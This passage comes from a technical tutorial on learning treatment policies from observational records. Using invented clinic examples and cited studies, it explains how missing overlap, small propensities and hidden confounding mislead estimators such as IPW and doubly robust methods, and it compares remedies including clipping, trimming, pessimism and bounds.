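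| The drug multiplies everyone's odds of death by the same factor | 10% | 25% |
| Severity makes no difference among treated patients | 40% | 40% |
| (Truth) | 30% | 35% |

The first two are the usual linear and logistic regressions without an interaction. Both would lead the clinic to treat everyone, because they extrapolate the drug's benefit from severe patients to mild ones. The third is what a decision tree fitted only to treated patients would predict. It leads to the right policy, although its prediction is 10 points too high. Testing the models on new records from the same doctors would not show which to trust, because those records would also contain no treated mild patients.

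Cerulli illustrates the same problem with a drawing of two actions, A and B, and one continuous characteristic. Records of A exist only above a certain value of the characteristic, and a straight line fits them. Below that value there are only records of B, so the analyst extends A's line to estimate its average there. A's true average departs from the extended line, which at one point puts A below B even though A is the better action. Extrapolation makes the analyst miss a good action in this example, whereas the linear and logistic models in the clinical example recommend a harmful one.

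Extrapolation can also be right. According to *Combining Online Learning and Offline Learning for Contextual Bandits with Deficient Support* (Tran-The, Gupta and colleagues, 2021), past data alone cannot remove the bias when the gap is large, except in the special case where the analyst can learn the outcome model of every action. In their setting, each action's expected outcome is a linear function of the characteristics, so enough varied records of an action from one part of the population determine its expected outcomes everywhere. But the estimate in the gap then depends on linearity, which the records cannot confirm there. Linearity also does not help with an action that nobody received.

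### The doubly robust estimator has nothing to correct with

The data include no treated mild patients, so the doubly robust estimator has no prediction errors it can use to correct the regression's predictions for mild patients under treatment. Its estimates are therefore also 20%, 25% and 40%, as in the table above.

The formula derived earlier for the estimator's error leads to the same conclusion:

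(μ̂ − μ) · (ê − e) / ê

Normally a good propensity model makes the second factor small. But when e is zero, that factor equals 1 for every positive ê, so the outcome model's whole error remains. The estimator is then guaranteed to be consistent only if the outcome model is right, rather than if either model is, and nobody can check the outcome model where overlap is missing.

The protection weakens well before the propensity reaches zero because it depends on the relative error in ê. If the true propensity is 0.5 and the estimate is 0.51, only 2% of the outcome model's error remains. If the true propensity is 0.01 and the estimate is 0.02, half remains. With the same true propensity, an estimate of 0.005 leaves an error of the original size but with the opposite sign.

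Sachdeva and colleagues tested how much the doubly robust estimator depends on the outcome model when support is missing. The estimator did well in their main experiments, where the outcome model was good. When they fitted the outcome model to fewer and fewer input features, the learned policies became substantially worse, much as they did with regression alone. *Demystify Doubly-Robust Estimation* (2026) makes the related point that, for average treatment effects, double robustness is a property of very large samples, and performance in samples of ordinary size depends critically on overlap.

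### Small propensities inflate the variance

Now suppose the doctors did occasionally give the drug to mild patients, with a propensity of 0.01. Overlap then holds, and IPW is unbiased if the propensities are known, but the estimate becomes very noisy.

Let p be the propensity of the action that the policy takes at x, and σ² the variance of the outcome under that action. For known propensities and a fixed outcome model, the variance of the doubly robust estimate satisfies

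n · Var(V̂) = Var(μ) + E[σ²/p] + E[(μ̂ − μ)² · (1 − p)/p]

The first term reflects differences between kinds of people and does not depend on the behaviour policy. The second comes from the randomness of outcomes and grows when fewer records agree with the policy being evaluated.

The third term comes from chance variation in who received the action. The estimator's correction multiplies the outcome model's error by the ratio 1{A = π(X)}/p, which is 1/p with probability p and zero otherwise, so its mean is 1 and its variance is 1/p − 1 = (1 − p)/p. The estimator overcorrects in samples where more people than expected received the action and undercorrects where fewer did. The factor (1 − p)/p is 1 at a propensity of 0.5, 9 at 0.1, 99 at 0.01 and 999 at 0.001.

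IPW is the special case in which μ̂ is zero for everyone, so the factor multiplies the whole squared mean outcome. By contrast, *Doubly Robust Policy Evaluation and Optimization* (2015) points out that, for a fixed outcome model, the variance of the regression estimate does not depend on the behaviour policy. A regression estimate can therefore have a small standard error even where it is pure extrapolation.

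For the policy of treating everyone, the mild patients' part of the IPW estimate has these terms:

- outcome noise: 0.5 × (0.3 × 0.7)/0.01 = 10.5
- the (1 − p)/p term: 0.5 × 0.3² × 99 ≈ 4.5
- differences between people: about 0.02

With 1,000 patients, the standard error is √(15/1,000) ≈ 0.12, or 12 points, while the true gap between treating everyone and treating only severe patients is 5 points. The clinic would need about 24,000 patients to bring the standard error down to half that gap. *Doubly Robust Policy Evaluation and Learning* (2011) recommends the doubly robust estimator to reduce the large variance of IPW. Here, even a perfect outcome model would reduce the standard error only from 12 points to 10, because no model of average risk can predict which of a handful of patients will die.

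About five mild patients receive the drug, each with a weight of 100. On average 1.5 of them die, and each death adds 10 percentage points to the estimated death rate for treating everyone. In 22% of samples none of them dies, and that estimate is about 20%, as it was when the propensity was zero. In another 33% exactly one dies, and treating everyone looks about as good as treating only severe patients. Overall, IPW ranks the worse of these two policies higher in nearly 40% of samples.

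With a propensity of 0.001, "unbiased" is an even less useful description. In 86% of samples, no treated mild patient dies, and the estimated death rate for treating everyone is again about 20%. In the other 14%, each death of a treated mild patient adds 100 percentage points, so the estimate is 120% or more. The average over all samples is the correct 35%, but no sample gives an estimate near it.

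### Why searching for the best policy makes this worse

Choosing the policy with the highest estimated value favours policies whose values are overestimated, whether through bias or chance. Underestimating a bad policy does no harm because the learner passes it over anyway, but overestimating it by the same amount may lead the learner to choose it. Economists call this the winner's curse, after auctions in which the highest bidder tends to be the one who most overestimated the prize.

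*Policy learning "without" overlap* (Jin, Ren and colleagues, 2022) uses two policies to illustrate how missing overlap can lead a learner to select the wrong one. The better policy is well covered by the data and its estimate lies close to the truth, while the worse policy is poorly covered and its estimate varies so widely that it often looks better. The clinic with a propensity of 0.01 fits this description. If the learner chooses between just two policies, treating everyone and treating only severe patients, the chosen policy's estimated death rate is about 28% on average, but its true rate averages about 32%, even though each policy's estimate is unbiased on its own.

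A more flexible policy class gives the learner more errors to choose from. Suppose the clinic also records ten equal-sized age groups, and age does not affect risk. The policy can now decide separately for the mild patients in each group. In each group, there is an 86% chance that no treated mild patient dies. When none dies, IPW estimates that the drug causes no deaths in that group, and the learner assigns the drug to its mild patients. On average, the learner would give the drug to 86% of mild patients, all of whom would be better off without it. The learned policy's estimated death rate is about 21%, but its true death rate is about 34%.

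Swaminathan and Joachims (2015), in *The Self-Normalized Estimator for Counterfactual Learning*, describe an extreme form of this problem that they call propensity overfitting. Ordinary overfitting fits accidental patterns in the outcomes, whereas propensity overfitting exploits the weights. The learner can improve a policy's estimated value by matching the recorded action in as many records as possible, or in as few as possible, almost regardless of the outcomes.

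Their example has k situations and k actions. The past system chose among the actions uniformly at random, so every propensity is 1/k. The right action for a situation gives a loss of −2 and any other action a loss of −1, where lower is better. No policy can have a true loss below −2. But if every situation in the sample is different, a fully flexible class includes a policy that chooses the recorded action every time. Each record then has weight k, so the policy's estimated loss is −k or lower. With 100 actions, the estimate is −100 or lower, at least 50 times the best possible loss of −2.

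Adding 2 to every loss does not solve the problem. The losses become 0 and 1, and a policy that disagrees with every record has an estimated loss of zero, the same as the truly best policy. The clinic example had the same error with deaths, where the policy with the fewest matching records looked best. The overlap assumption holds here because all the propensities are positive. The error comes from small propensities combined with a policy class flexible enough to match or avoid individual records.

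Swaminathan and Joachims found the same behaviour in four real datasets, where a policy had to assign a set of yes/no labels to each item. In one of them, with 22 labels and 21,519 training items, the past system got 3.4 labels wrong per item. A policy trained with IPW on negative losses got 2.2 wrong. When the losses were shifted to be positive, the same method got 17.3 wrong, worse than random guessing. The average weight, which should be close to 1, was 2.8 for the policy trained on negative losses and 0.000 for the one trained on positive losses. The second policy had learned to avoid nearly every choice in the records. This happened even though the method already capped large weights and penalised estimates with high variance. Dividing the estimate by the average weight, known as self-normalisation, brought the error to 2.1 labels whether the losses were negative or positive.

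The average weight is therefore worth computing again for the learned policy, because a check of a few candidate policies beforehand can miss the one that the search finds.

### What happens to the guarantees

Kitagawa and Tetenov's regret bound is C · (M/κ) · √(v/n), where the VC dimension v is 2 for the clinic's four policies and M is 1. Ignoring the constant C, 1,000 patients give a bound of 9 points if the smallest propensity κ is 0.5. If κ is 0.01, the bound is 447 points, although regret cannot exceed 100 points and the worst of the four policies has a regret of 15. Lowering the bound to 5 points would take 3,200 patients if κ is 0.5 and 8 million if κ is 0.01. Jin and colleagues restate the bound with the smallest propensity under the square root. In that form, 1,000 patients would still give a bound of 45 points if κ is 0.01.

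The bound depends on the least likely action that any policy in the class might take, even if only bad policies take it. In the clinic with a propensity of 0.01, the records cover the best policy very well, since its actions have propensities of 0.99 for mild patients and 0.5 for severe ones. The bound is still uninformative because the class also contains policies that treat mild patients. A learner that maximises point estimates needs all its policies to be well covered because of the winner's curse. Pessimism, which ranks policies by a lower confidence limit, reduces that need.

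Overlap can also hold while strict overlap fails, if propensities come arbitrarily close to zero for some people. Khan and Tamer (2010), in *Irregular Identification, Support Conditions, and Inverse Weight Estimation*, studied this case for average treatment effects, among other quantities. If identifying the effect requires arbitrarily large weights, unlimited data would still determine it, but no estimator converges at the usual √(1/n) rate. The actual rate depends on how often extreme propensities occur. Khan and Tamer warn that estimates can be numerically unstable, have large standard errors, or both.

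The reason is that the variance formula contains the average of 1/p, which can be infinite even when every p is positive, for example when the propensities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. *How Much Weak Overlap Can Doubly Robust T-Statistics Handle?* (2025) describes the possible cases with a parameter γ, where the share of people whose propensity is below a small number t is roughly proportional to t^(γ − 1). If γ is above 2, the weights have finite variance and the usual rate is attainable. If γ is below 2, their variance is infinite, and the error of a plain IPW average typically shrinks at the rate n^(−(1 − 1/γ)). With γ = 1.5 this is n^(−1/3), so halving the error takes eight times as many records instead of the usual four.

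According to the same paper, doubly robust methods can still give valid confidence intervals for some values of γ below 2 if the functions the analyst estimates are smooth enough. Their smoothness, roughly the number of derivatives they have, must exceed the number of characteristics divided by √2. With ten characteristics, that means more than seven derivatives, and the analyst would have to assume this smoothness in the parts of the population where few people received the action.

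## Learning a policy when coverage is thin

No method can recover outcomes that the records don't contain. When coverage is thin, an analyst can still change how the estimator weights the records, which policies the learner considers, or how it chooses among them. Each of these changes requires the analyst either to make an assumption about the missing outcomes or to give up the policies that depend on them.

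In the earlier clinic example, doctors gave the drug to half the severe patients and to few or none of the mild ones. The best policy treats only severe patients, and 30% of all patients die under it. If the clinic treated everyone, 35% would die.

### Changing the weights

Clipping caps every weight at a limit M. Suppose mild patients had a propensity of 0.01 for the drug, so IPW would give those treated a weight of 100, and the analyst sets M to 20. The standard error of the estimated death rate for treating everyone falls from 12 percentage points to 3. But each treated mild patient now counts for a fifth of what they should, so the estimate centres on 23% when the true rate is 35%. The estimate for treating only severe patients stays at 30%. The clinic therefore ranks treating everyone, the worse policy, higher in about 99% of samples, up from nearly 40% without clipping.

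Where the propensity e is below 1/M, clipping weights at M keeps only a share eM of the true contribution and replaces the rest with zero. Clipping is safer inside the doubly robust estimator, where it leaves uncorrected a share 1 − eM of the outcome model's error, and that error is small if the outcome model is good. Clipping does not help where the propensity is zero, because there are no weights to cap.

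Self-normalisation divides the IPW estimate by the average weight:

V̂(π) = Σᵢ wᵢYᵢ / Σᵢ wᵢ

If no mild patient ever received the drug, IPW estimates that 20% of patients would die if everyone were treated, and the average weight is 0.5. The self-normalised estimate is therefore 0.20/0.5 = 0.40. Sachdeva and colleagues prove that the expected average weight is one minus the share of people for whom the policy takes an unsupported action. Dividing by the average weight amounts to assuming that those people would fare as well, on average, as the people the records cover. The estimate no longer depends on whether the clinic counts deaths or survivors, and the clinic correctly chooses to treat only severe patients.

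That assumption is unsafe when the uncovered people are the sickest. In a second hypothetical clinic, doctors never give the drug to severe patients because they think those patients are too frail for it. Half the mild patients receive it, and it lowers their death rate from 20% to 10%. Among severe patients, 60% die without the drug and 80% would die with it.

| Policy | True deaths | Self-normalised estimate |
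|---|---|---|
| Treat only mild patients | 35% | 35% |
| Treat no one | 40% | 40% |
| Treat everyone | 45% | 10% |
| Treat only severe patients | 50% | 20% |

The two worst policies now look best, because their estimates include only mild patients.

### Changing the question

Trimming means removing people with extreme propensities and learning a policy for the rest. In the first clinic, this would remove the mild patients, and the learned policy would give severe patients the drug. The analysis would offer no recommendation for mild patients, so the clinic would have to keep treating them as before. The policy's estimated value applies only to the people who remain after trimming.

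Kallus (2019), in *More Efficient Policy Learning via Optimal Retargeting*, studies a softer version. The learner gives each type of person a weight w(x) and maximises the weighted value

Σₓ P(X = x) · w(x) · μ(π(x), x)

For two actions, a common weight is w = e(1 − e), where e is the propensity of treatment. Without the weight, the outcome noise of treated people contributes a term proportional to 1/e to the variance, which goes to infinity as e goes to zero. Weighting multiplies this term by w², making it proportional to e(1 − e)², which goes to zero instead.

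Kallus proves that changing the population sometimes does not change which policy is best. If the policy class contains a policy that takes the best action for every person, that policy remains the best under any positive weights, because it is best for each type of person separately.

The condition matters when the policy class is restricted. Suppose mild patients have a propensity of 0.01, the clinic must treat everyone or no one, and the drug raises deaths among mild patients from 20% to 50%. Treating no one is better for the whole population, with 40% deaths against 45% if everyone is treated. In the reweighted population, mild patients count a twenty-fifth as much as severe ones, so treating everyone appears far better, with 40% deaths against 58% if no one is treated. Kallus reports that retargeting significantly improved learned policies in simulations and in a study of job counselling.

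Another option is to consider only policies that shift current practice. In 2019 Edward Kennedy proposed interventions that multiply each person's odds of treatment by a factor δ, so that a propensity e becomes

δe / (δe + 1 − e)

Propensities of zero and one stay unchanged, so the records cover every such policy without any overlap assumption. *Positivity-free Policy Learning with Observational Data* (Zhao, Chambaz and colleagues, 2023) lets δ depend on a person's characteristics and searches for the best function δ(x).

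In the first clinic, setting δ to 9 for severe patients raises their chance of treatment from 50% to 90%. If no mild patient received the drug, their chance of treatment stays at zero whatever the value of δ. The overall death rate falls from 35% under current practice to 31%, close to the 30% under the best policy. A treated record gets weight δ/(δe + 1 − e), which is never more than δ when δ is above 1. With δ at 9, treated severe patients get a weight of 1.8 and untreated ones 0.2.

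The weights stay small only when the shift is modest. At a propensity of 0.01, treating half the mild patients requires δ = 99, and each treated mild patient again has a weight of 50. The policies also randomise, so two identical patients may be treated differently, which some institutions will not accept.

Such a policy is defined in terms of the propensities, so applying it requires them even after learning is over. A good outcome model therefore cannot make up for a bad propensity model. Zhao and colleagues require both models' errors to shrink faster than n^(−1/4). Under that condition, they show that regret shrinks at the usual √(1/n) rate for smooth, convex classes described by a fixed number of parameters. They leave finite-sample bounds like those of Athey and Wager as an open problem.

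The main simulation had 1,000 records and two groups of people. At average values of the other characteristics, the probability of treatment was about 29% in one group and 2% in the other. The policy had to treat the two groups at nearly the same rate. Over 100 repetitions, the standard regression, IPW and doubly robust methods produced the worst policies. Incremental policies learned by regression or by an efficient estimator were the best, while incremental policies learned by weighting alone varied widely. A second test used hospital records of diabetes patients but simulated their outcomes, since nobody could check the learned policies against real ones. The incremental methods did better there too. In both tests, however, the standard methods searched deterministic linear rules and the incremental methods searched randomised rules, so part of the advantage may come from the policy class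 rather than from how the methods handle overlap.

### Restricting the choices or filling in the outcomes

When some propensities are exactly zero, Sachdeva and colleagues consider three remedies.

The simplest approach is to forbid every unsupported action and rescale the remaining probabilities to sum to one. IPW then has no support bias. But the policy can never choose an action that was unsupported for a given person, even if many similar people received it and did well. The system must also compute the old propensities for every new person.

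An analyst can instead assume an outcome wherever the policy takes an unsupported action and add these values to the IPW estimate. The bias is then the average error of the assumed values. A cautious analyst assumes the worst possible outcome, while a more confident one uses a regression's prediction.

The last remedy limits the policies. Let s(π) be the share of people for whom the policy π takes an unsupported action. The learner considers only policies with s(π) below some limit. Nobody has to compute s(π) directly, because the average weight approaches 1 − s(π). If the analyst adds a constant k to every outcome, the IPW estimate becomes approximately

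V̂(π) + k − k · s(π)

so the constant acts as a price on unsupported actions. An accidental choice of coding can ruin IPW, and the same arithmetic lets an analyst choose the coding on purpose.

Suppose the first clinic scores each death as k − 1 and each survival as k, where k is a constant. After subtracting k from every policy's total, treating everyone scores −0.20 − 0.5k and treating only severe patients scores −0.30. The clinic therefore makes the correct choice, treating only severe patients, when k exceeds 0.2. Choosing k is equivalent to assuming a death rate of k for treated mild patients, and the break-even value of 20% is their known death rate without the drug. Setting k = 1 gives the survival coding. Restricting policies this way needs no regression model, but it still involves an assumption about the missing outcomes.

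Sachdeva and colleagues compared the remedies on the image and credit-card datasets. For the images, the actions were ten possible labels, with a reward of 1 for a correct label and 0 for a wrong one. The behaviour policy was a briefly trained neural network with 57% accuracy. They increased the share of actions without support by making this policy's choices less random. For the credit-card data, they used 20 features of each transaction as its characteristics and the other eight as the outcomes of eight actions. The behaviour policy's average reward was 0.71.

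Restricting the policies and doubly robust estimation did well on both datasets. On the images, the accuracy of the restricted policies depended on how the analyst chose k:

| Actions without support | k chosen with the true outcomes | k chosen using rare actions | k chosen assuming the worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| 43% | 88.4% | 88.4% | 88.4% |
| 60% | 86.8% | 86.8% | 86.8% |
| 69% | 86.5% | 85.3% | 85.3% |
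| 77% | 85.3% | 85.3% | 84.1% |
| 81% | 85.2% | 84.7% | 83.5% |

The "rare actions" method estimates the rewards of unsupported actions from the actions with the smallest non-zero propensities. On the credit-card data, its policies had a reward of 0.793 with full support and 0.759 when 80% of actions were unsupported.

Forbidding unsupported actions did poorly even though it had no support bias, and it gained the least from more data. Sachdeva and colleagues suspect that the rule often removed the best action. They recommend restricting the set of policies instead, especially when the regression model may be wrong.

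That recommendation may not carry over to gaps in coverage caused by guidelines. In the image data, a correct label could lack support for one picture but have plenty for similar ones, so a neural network could learn when to use it. In a clinic where no mild patient received the drug, there are no similar treated patients to learn from.

### Choosing by the lower confidence limit

The remedies above change the estimates or the set of policies being compared. Pessimism instead changes how the learner chooses among them. The idea comes from reinforcement learning, which studies policies that make many decisions in sequence, and Jin and colleagues adapted it to single decisions.

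The method first uses the known propensities to compute a doubly robust estimate V̂(π) of each policy's value. It then computes a penalty u(π) that is large when the policy's actions have small propensities, and chooses the policy with the highest V̂(π) − u(π).

Suppose the penalties are large enough that, with high probability, every estimate is within u(π) of the true value V(π). The guarantee then follows in three lines, where π̂ is the chosen policy and π* the best one:

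V(π̂) ≥ V̂(π̂) − u(π̂)

V̂(π̂) − u(π̂) ≥ V̂(π*) − u(π*)

V̂(π*) − u(π*) ≥ V(π*) − 2u(π*)

The first line holds because the estimate for π̂ is off by at most u(π̂). The second holds because π̂ has the highest penalised estimate. The third holds because V̂(π*) is at least V(π*) − u(π*). Together they give

**regret ≤ 2u(π*)**

The regret bound includes only the best policy's penalty. A poorly covered policy can still have an inflated value estimate, but its penalty is also large, so it cannot be chosen because of estimation error alone.

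The penalty is a constant β times a measure of the estimate's spread. The main part of that measure is

(1/n) · √( Σᵢ 1/e(π(Xᵢ) | Xᵢ) )

Jin and colleagues use the largest of three quantities: this one, a version based on the weights of the records whose action matches the policy's, and a correction that is usually smaller. If the policy would assign anyone in the records an action that has zero propensity for that person, they set the policy's estimate to minus infinity.

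With 1,000 patients and a propensity of 0.01 for mild patients, the spread is about 4 points for treating only severe patients and 23 points for treating everyone. Because a lower death rate is better, the clinic adds the penalty to the estimated death rate. With β = 1, treating only severe patients scores about 34%. Treating everyone scores about 43% even in the misleading samples where no treated mild patient dies, so the clinic almost never chooses it. If the clinic used IPW to count survivors, it would still choose wrongly in about 7% of samples, since a few survivors with weights of 100 can outweigh the penalty. Without the penalty, it would choose wrongly in about 37%.

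Let κ* be the smallest propensity among the best policy's actions. Up to logarithmic factors, regret is at most of order

√(v / (κ* · n))

where v measures the flexibility of the policy class, as the VC dimension does for two actions. In the clinic, κ* is 0.5, whether the propensity of the drug for mild patients is 0.01 or one in a million. Jin and colleagues also prove that no method can do much better. For any learner, some population with the same κ* gives an expected regret of at least 0.12 · √(v/(κ* · n)), provided there are enough records.

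If the data cover the best policy poorly, there is still a weaker guarantee that the learner will do about as well as any well-covered policy in the class.

The constants in these results are large. For the clinic's four policies, 1,000 patients and 95% confidence, the theory requires β to be about 67. The upper bound on regret is then above 100 points, which is too large to be informative. Reducing it to 5 points would take about 20 million patients. The theorem is useful for identifying which propensities matter, but not for deciding how large the penalty should be. Jin and colleagues choose β by cross-validation, which doesn't carry the theorem's guarantee, and their search for the best decision tree is approximate.

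In the paper's simulations, the benefit of pessimism depended on how often each action was recorded. In one, the best of five actions made up 90% of the records and the second best only 1%. Choosing the action with the highest average often missed the best one because the second best looked better by chance, and pessimism largely prevented this error. In another, the best action made up 10% of the records and a nearly equal one 80%. Both methods missed the best action, but pessimism chose the nearly equal one. When all five actions were equally common, the methods performed alike.

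Pessimism can also make the learned policy worse. In simulations with ten actions and decision trees, where each action alternated between good and poor coverage, a small penalty raised the learned policy's value but a large one lowered it. Both methods did badly when the best actions were the rare ones.

Jin and colleagues also turned 33 public classification datasets into decision problems. The past actions came from an algorithm that learned as it went, so the propensities of actions it estimated to be poor shrank over time. Pessimism gave better policies in many of the datasets, with the largest gains where propensities could shrink quickly. The two methods performed about equally where propensities shrank slowly.

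In all these tests a computer sampled the actions, so the propensities were known exactly. The theory also requires known propensities, so it doesn't apply to most medical records. Suppose the clinic's true propensity for mild patients is 0.01 but a model estimates it at 0.05. The estimated death rate for treating everyone drops to about 23%, and its penalty from 23 points to about 10. Their total, 33.5%, is now slightly below the 34.3% for treating only severe patients, so the pessimistic learner recommends the harmful policy. Jin and colleagues expect the extension to estimated propensities to be difficult, because rare actions provide little evidence of how wrong their estimated propensities are.

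### Bounding what the records cannot show

When nobody in a group received an action, an analyst can report a range for the outcome of a policy that assigns it. If no mild patients were treated, their death rate under treatment could be anywhere from 0% to 100%, so the death rate from treating everyone lies between 20% and 70%. The width of the range is the share of people in such groups times the difference between the highest and lowest possible outcomes, and more records of the same kind do not narrow it.

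Khan, Saveski and Ugander (2023), in *Off-policy evaluation beyond overlap*, narrow the range by assuming that similar people have similar average outcomes. For each action a, the means μ(a, x) and μ(a, x′) of two types of people may differ by at most L times the distance between x and x′. For an uncovered person with characteristics x, this gives the bounds

- lower: the largest value of μ̂(a, x′) − L · distance(x, x′) over all covered x′
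- upper: the smallest value of μ̂(a, x′) + L · distance(x, x′) over all covered x′

Suppose the clinic scores severity from 0 to 10, with mild patients at 2 and severe ones at 6. Treated severe patients die at a rate of 40%. If one point of severity changes the death rate under the drug by at most L = 3 percentage points, the rate for mild patients, if treated, lies between 28% and 52%. The overall death rate from treating everyone then lies between 34% and 46%. Treating only severe patients gives 30%, so the clinic can rule out treating everyone. The same conclusion holds for any L below 5 percentage points.

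Khan and colleagues recommend finding the value of L at which the decision would change and asking whether that value is plausible. The covered records can show that L is too small, but they cannot show that it is large enough, because outcomes may change faster inside the gap.

They tested the method on visits to the Yahoo! front page, which had shown articles at random, so the true click rates could be estimated. They kept only the records consistent with a policy that never showed certain articles to certain users, and then evaluated policies that did. The intervals with L = 1 were narrower than those based only on a click rate lying between 0 and 1, by 73.5% when 16.8% of the records fell in the gap and by 91.5% when 4.3% did. A regression without bounds overestimated the click rates.

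These intervals do not account for sampling error, and Khan and colleagues leave confidence intervals for future work. In another experiment with 1,000 records, even the interval based only on the assumption that outcomes are bounded missed the true value by more than 0.01 a quarter of the time. With 10,000 records, it missed by that much less than 1% of the time. The error in the smoothness bounds shrinks more slowly when there are more characteristics. With d characteristics, it shrinks roughly at the rate n^(−1/(d + 2)), so halving it takes about 8 times as many records when d is 1 and about 4,000 times as many when d is 10.

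Bounds on each policy can also guide the choice of one. Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2021), in *Safe Policy Learning through Extrapolation*, consider records produced by a fixed rule, so that every propensity is either zero or one. Their method works as follows:

1. Estimate outcomes wherever a new policy agrees with the existing rule.
2. List all the outcome models that fit those estimates and satisfy an assumption such as smoothness.
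3. Find each policy's lowest value under any of these models.
4. Choose the policy whose lowest value is highest.

The records cover all the existing rule's actions, so its value is the same under every model. With unlimited data, the chosen policy is therefore never worse than the existing rule if the rule is in the policy class and the true model is on the list. With finite data, the analyst can limit the probability of doing worse. The loss compared with the best policy is at most a measure of how much the listed models differ.

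In an artificial example, one action was better for everyone, but the existing rule gave it only to people above a cut-off. The safe policy lowered the cut-off part of the way and raised the average outcome by 2.5%, compared with 4.2% for giving everyone the action. It kept the old decision below the new cut-off because the action would still be harmful there under some smooth model.

How far a new policy can safely depart from the old rule also depends on which action the old rule gave to more kinds of people. Suppose the old rule treats only patients who are both old and diabetic, and the analyst assumes that the effects of age and diabetes are additive. The records contain untreated outcomes for the other three combinations of age and diabetes, which is enough to predict how old diabetic patients would do without treatment. But they contain treated outcomes for only one combination, so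 the method can recommend withdrawing treatment from those patients but never extending it to others.

Ben-Michael and colleagues applied the method to a risk assessment that judges in Dane County, Wisconsin, use when deciding whether to release people before trial. One part of it adds up points for the current offence, pending charges and past convictions, and flags anyone with four or more points as at elevated risk of a new violent offence. The data covered 1,891 cases, 109 of which led to such an offence. An experiment had randomised whether the judge saw the assessment, but the points alone determined the flag, so nobody with a given score could have been flagged differently.

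The result depended on the penalty assigned to a new violent offence. The safe policy flagged fewer people when the penalty was low enough, but kept the existing rule when it was high. For the separate recommendation about cash bail, the data were too noisy to justify any change. A safe policy may match the existing rule only because there is too little information about the alternatives, so a match is not evidence that the rule is good.

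When Khan and colleagues compared their method with Ben-Michael and colleagues' in a simulation, the latter's bounds were 40–60% wider. The extra width comes from confidence limits that hold for all types of people at once. These limits help guarantee safety when choosing a policy, but they are wider than necessary for evaluating a single one.

### Abstaining

A policy can also abstain, leaving some decisions to someone else. In *Policy Learning with Abstention* (AISTATS 2026), Sawarni, Jin and colleagues credit each abstention with the value of a random guess plus a small bonus. Their learner first finds all the policies whose estimated values are close to the best, then allows abstention for the people on whom those policies disagree.

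With known propensities, the regret shrinks at a rate of about 1/n, where n is the number of records, instead of the usual √(1/n). Ignoring constants, 10,000 records would give a regret of 0.0001 instead of 0.01. A doubly robust version extends the result to estimated propensities. The bonus for abstaining partly explains the faster rate, because the learner no longer has to choose an action when the options are nearly tied. Whether the bonus is realistic depends on who makes the decision when the policy abstains. Referring a patient to an experienced doctor may be much better than guessing, but it also takes time.

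A learner that abstains when policies with similar estimated values recommend different treatments may still fail to abstain where data are missing. If mild patients have a 0.01 probability of treatment, treating everyone and treating only severe patients often have similar estimated values, and a learner that detects this would refer mild patients to a doctor. If that probability is zero and the clinic applies IPW to deaths, treating everyone appears clearly best, with an estimated death rate of 20%. With enough records, no other policy has a similar estimate, so the learner doesn't abstain, even though the data include no treated mild patients.

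### Which remedy to use

The choice of method depends mainly on who made the past decisions and why the gap in the data exists. If software chose actions at random and recorded their probabilities, pessimism is a good default. If people made the decisions, the propensities are estimates, and it is safer to trim the population or consider only modest shifts from current practice. Clipping and self-normalisation can stabilise an estimate when all the relevant actions have some records, but neither should be used to choose between policies that differ mainly where the data have a gap.

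When a guideline has kept some patients from ever receiving a treatment, the records alone can't show how they would have fared on it. The clinic can keep following the guideline, or it can use outside knowledge to bound the missing outcomes if experts can defend a limit on how quickly outcomes change across patients. A simple test for any method is to recode the outcome, for example by counting survivors instead of deaths. If the recommended policy changes, the method is probably filling in missing outcomes with an arbitrary number.

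All of these remedies assume unconfoundedness for the outcomes in the records. Suppose the clinic's doctors gave the drug to severe patients who looked strong, but did not record how strong they looked. The 40% death rate among treated severe patients would then make the drug look better than it is. Every method above would use that figure without correcting it, and pessimism would penalize it only slightly because so many records support it.

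Caution also does harm when past practice was wrong. Suppose, as before, that the drug would cut deaths among mild patients to 10%. Trimming, incremental policies and pessimism would all leave mild patients untreated when their propensity is zero, so at least 30% of all patients would die, compared with 25% if the clinic treated everyone. The clinic could discover its mistake only by giving the drug to some mild patients, ideally chosen at random.

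## How hidden confounding selects the wrong policy

Good coverage does not protect a learner from hidden confounding. Take a new clinic where half the patients are mild cases and half are severe, but nobody wrote down which were which. The outcome is recovery, so higher is better. The true figures (again invented) are these:

| Group | Recovery without the drug | Recovery with the drug | Share the doctors treated |
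|---|---|---|---|
| Mild | 80% | 90% | 20% |
| Severe | 30% | 40% | 80% |

The drug raises every patient's chance of recovery by 10 percentage points. If the clinic treated everyone, 65% would recover, and if it treated no one, 55% would.

The files record only who got the drug and who recovered. Four in five treated patients had severe cases, so the recovery rate among treated patients was 0.8 × 40% + 0.2 × 90% = 50%. Only one in five untreated patients had a severe case, and the recovery rate among untreated patients was 70%. The drug seems to lower the recovery rate by 20 percentage points, so the learner recommends treating no one.

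The overlap checks reveal no problem. Every patient's propensity, estimated from the files, is 0.5. With 1,000 files, either policy has an effective sample size of 500 and an average weight of 1. IPW, regression and the doubly robust estimator all give 50% for treating everyone and 70% for treating no one, because without recorded characteristics each reduces to a group average.

### More records make the choice worse

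With unlimited data, the estimates and their biases are as follows:

| Policy | Estimate | True value | Bias b |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treat everyone | 50% | 65% | −15 points |
| Treat no one | 70% | 55% | +15 points |

To estimate recovery if everyone were treated, the estimator applies the treated patients' 50% recovery rate to the untreated half. With the drug, 80% of that half would have recovered, so the bias is 0.5 × (50 − 80) = −15 percentage points. To estimate recovery if no one were treated, it applies the untreated patients' 70% recovery rate to the treated half. Only 40% of that half would have recovered without the drug, so the bias is 0.5 × (70 − 40) = +15 points.

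Without sampling error, the regret inequality given at the start allows a regret of up to 15 − (−15) = 30 points. The actual regret is 30 − 20 = 10 points, because the chosen policy's estimate is 20 points higher than the best policy's.

The new policy also does worse than the doctors' own decisions. Under those decisions, 60% of patients recovered, a rate the clinic can calculate from its records without assumptions. The clinic expects the new policy to raise recovery to 70%, but recovery falls to 55%.

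Small samples sometimes avoid the error by chance. With 10 treated and 10 untreated patients, the drug looks better in 12% of samples. With 50 of each, that happens in about 1%, and with 500 of each it practically never happens. As the sample grows, the 95% confidence interval for the drug's effect narrows around the wrong number. It runs from about −39 to −1 points with 100 files, from −26 to −14 with 1,000, and from −20.6 to −19.4 with 100,000. The interval accounts for chance in which patients ended up in the files, but not for how the doctors chose whom to treat.

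### Why the records cannot show the failure

A second clinic could have doctors who toss a coin to decide who gets the drug, and a drug that really does lower the recovery rate from 70% to 50%. Its files would look exactly like the first clinic's, with half the patients getting the drug and 50% of them recovering, compared with 70% of the others. Any test that uses only the files must therefore give the same answer for both clinics, even though treating no one is the right policy in the second and the wrong one in the first.

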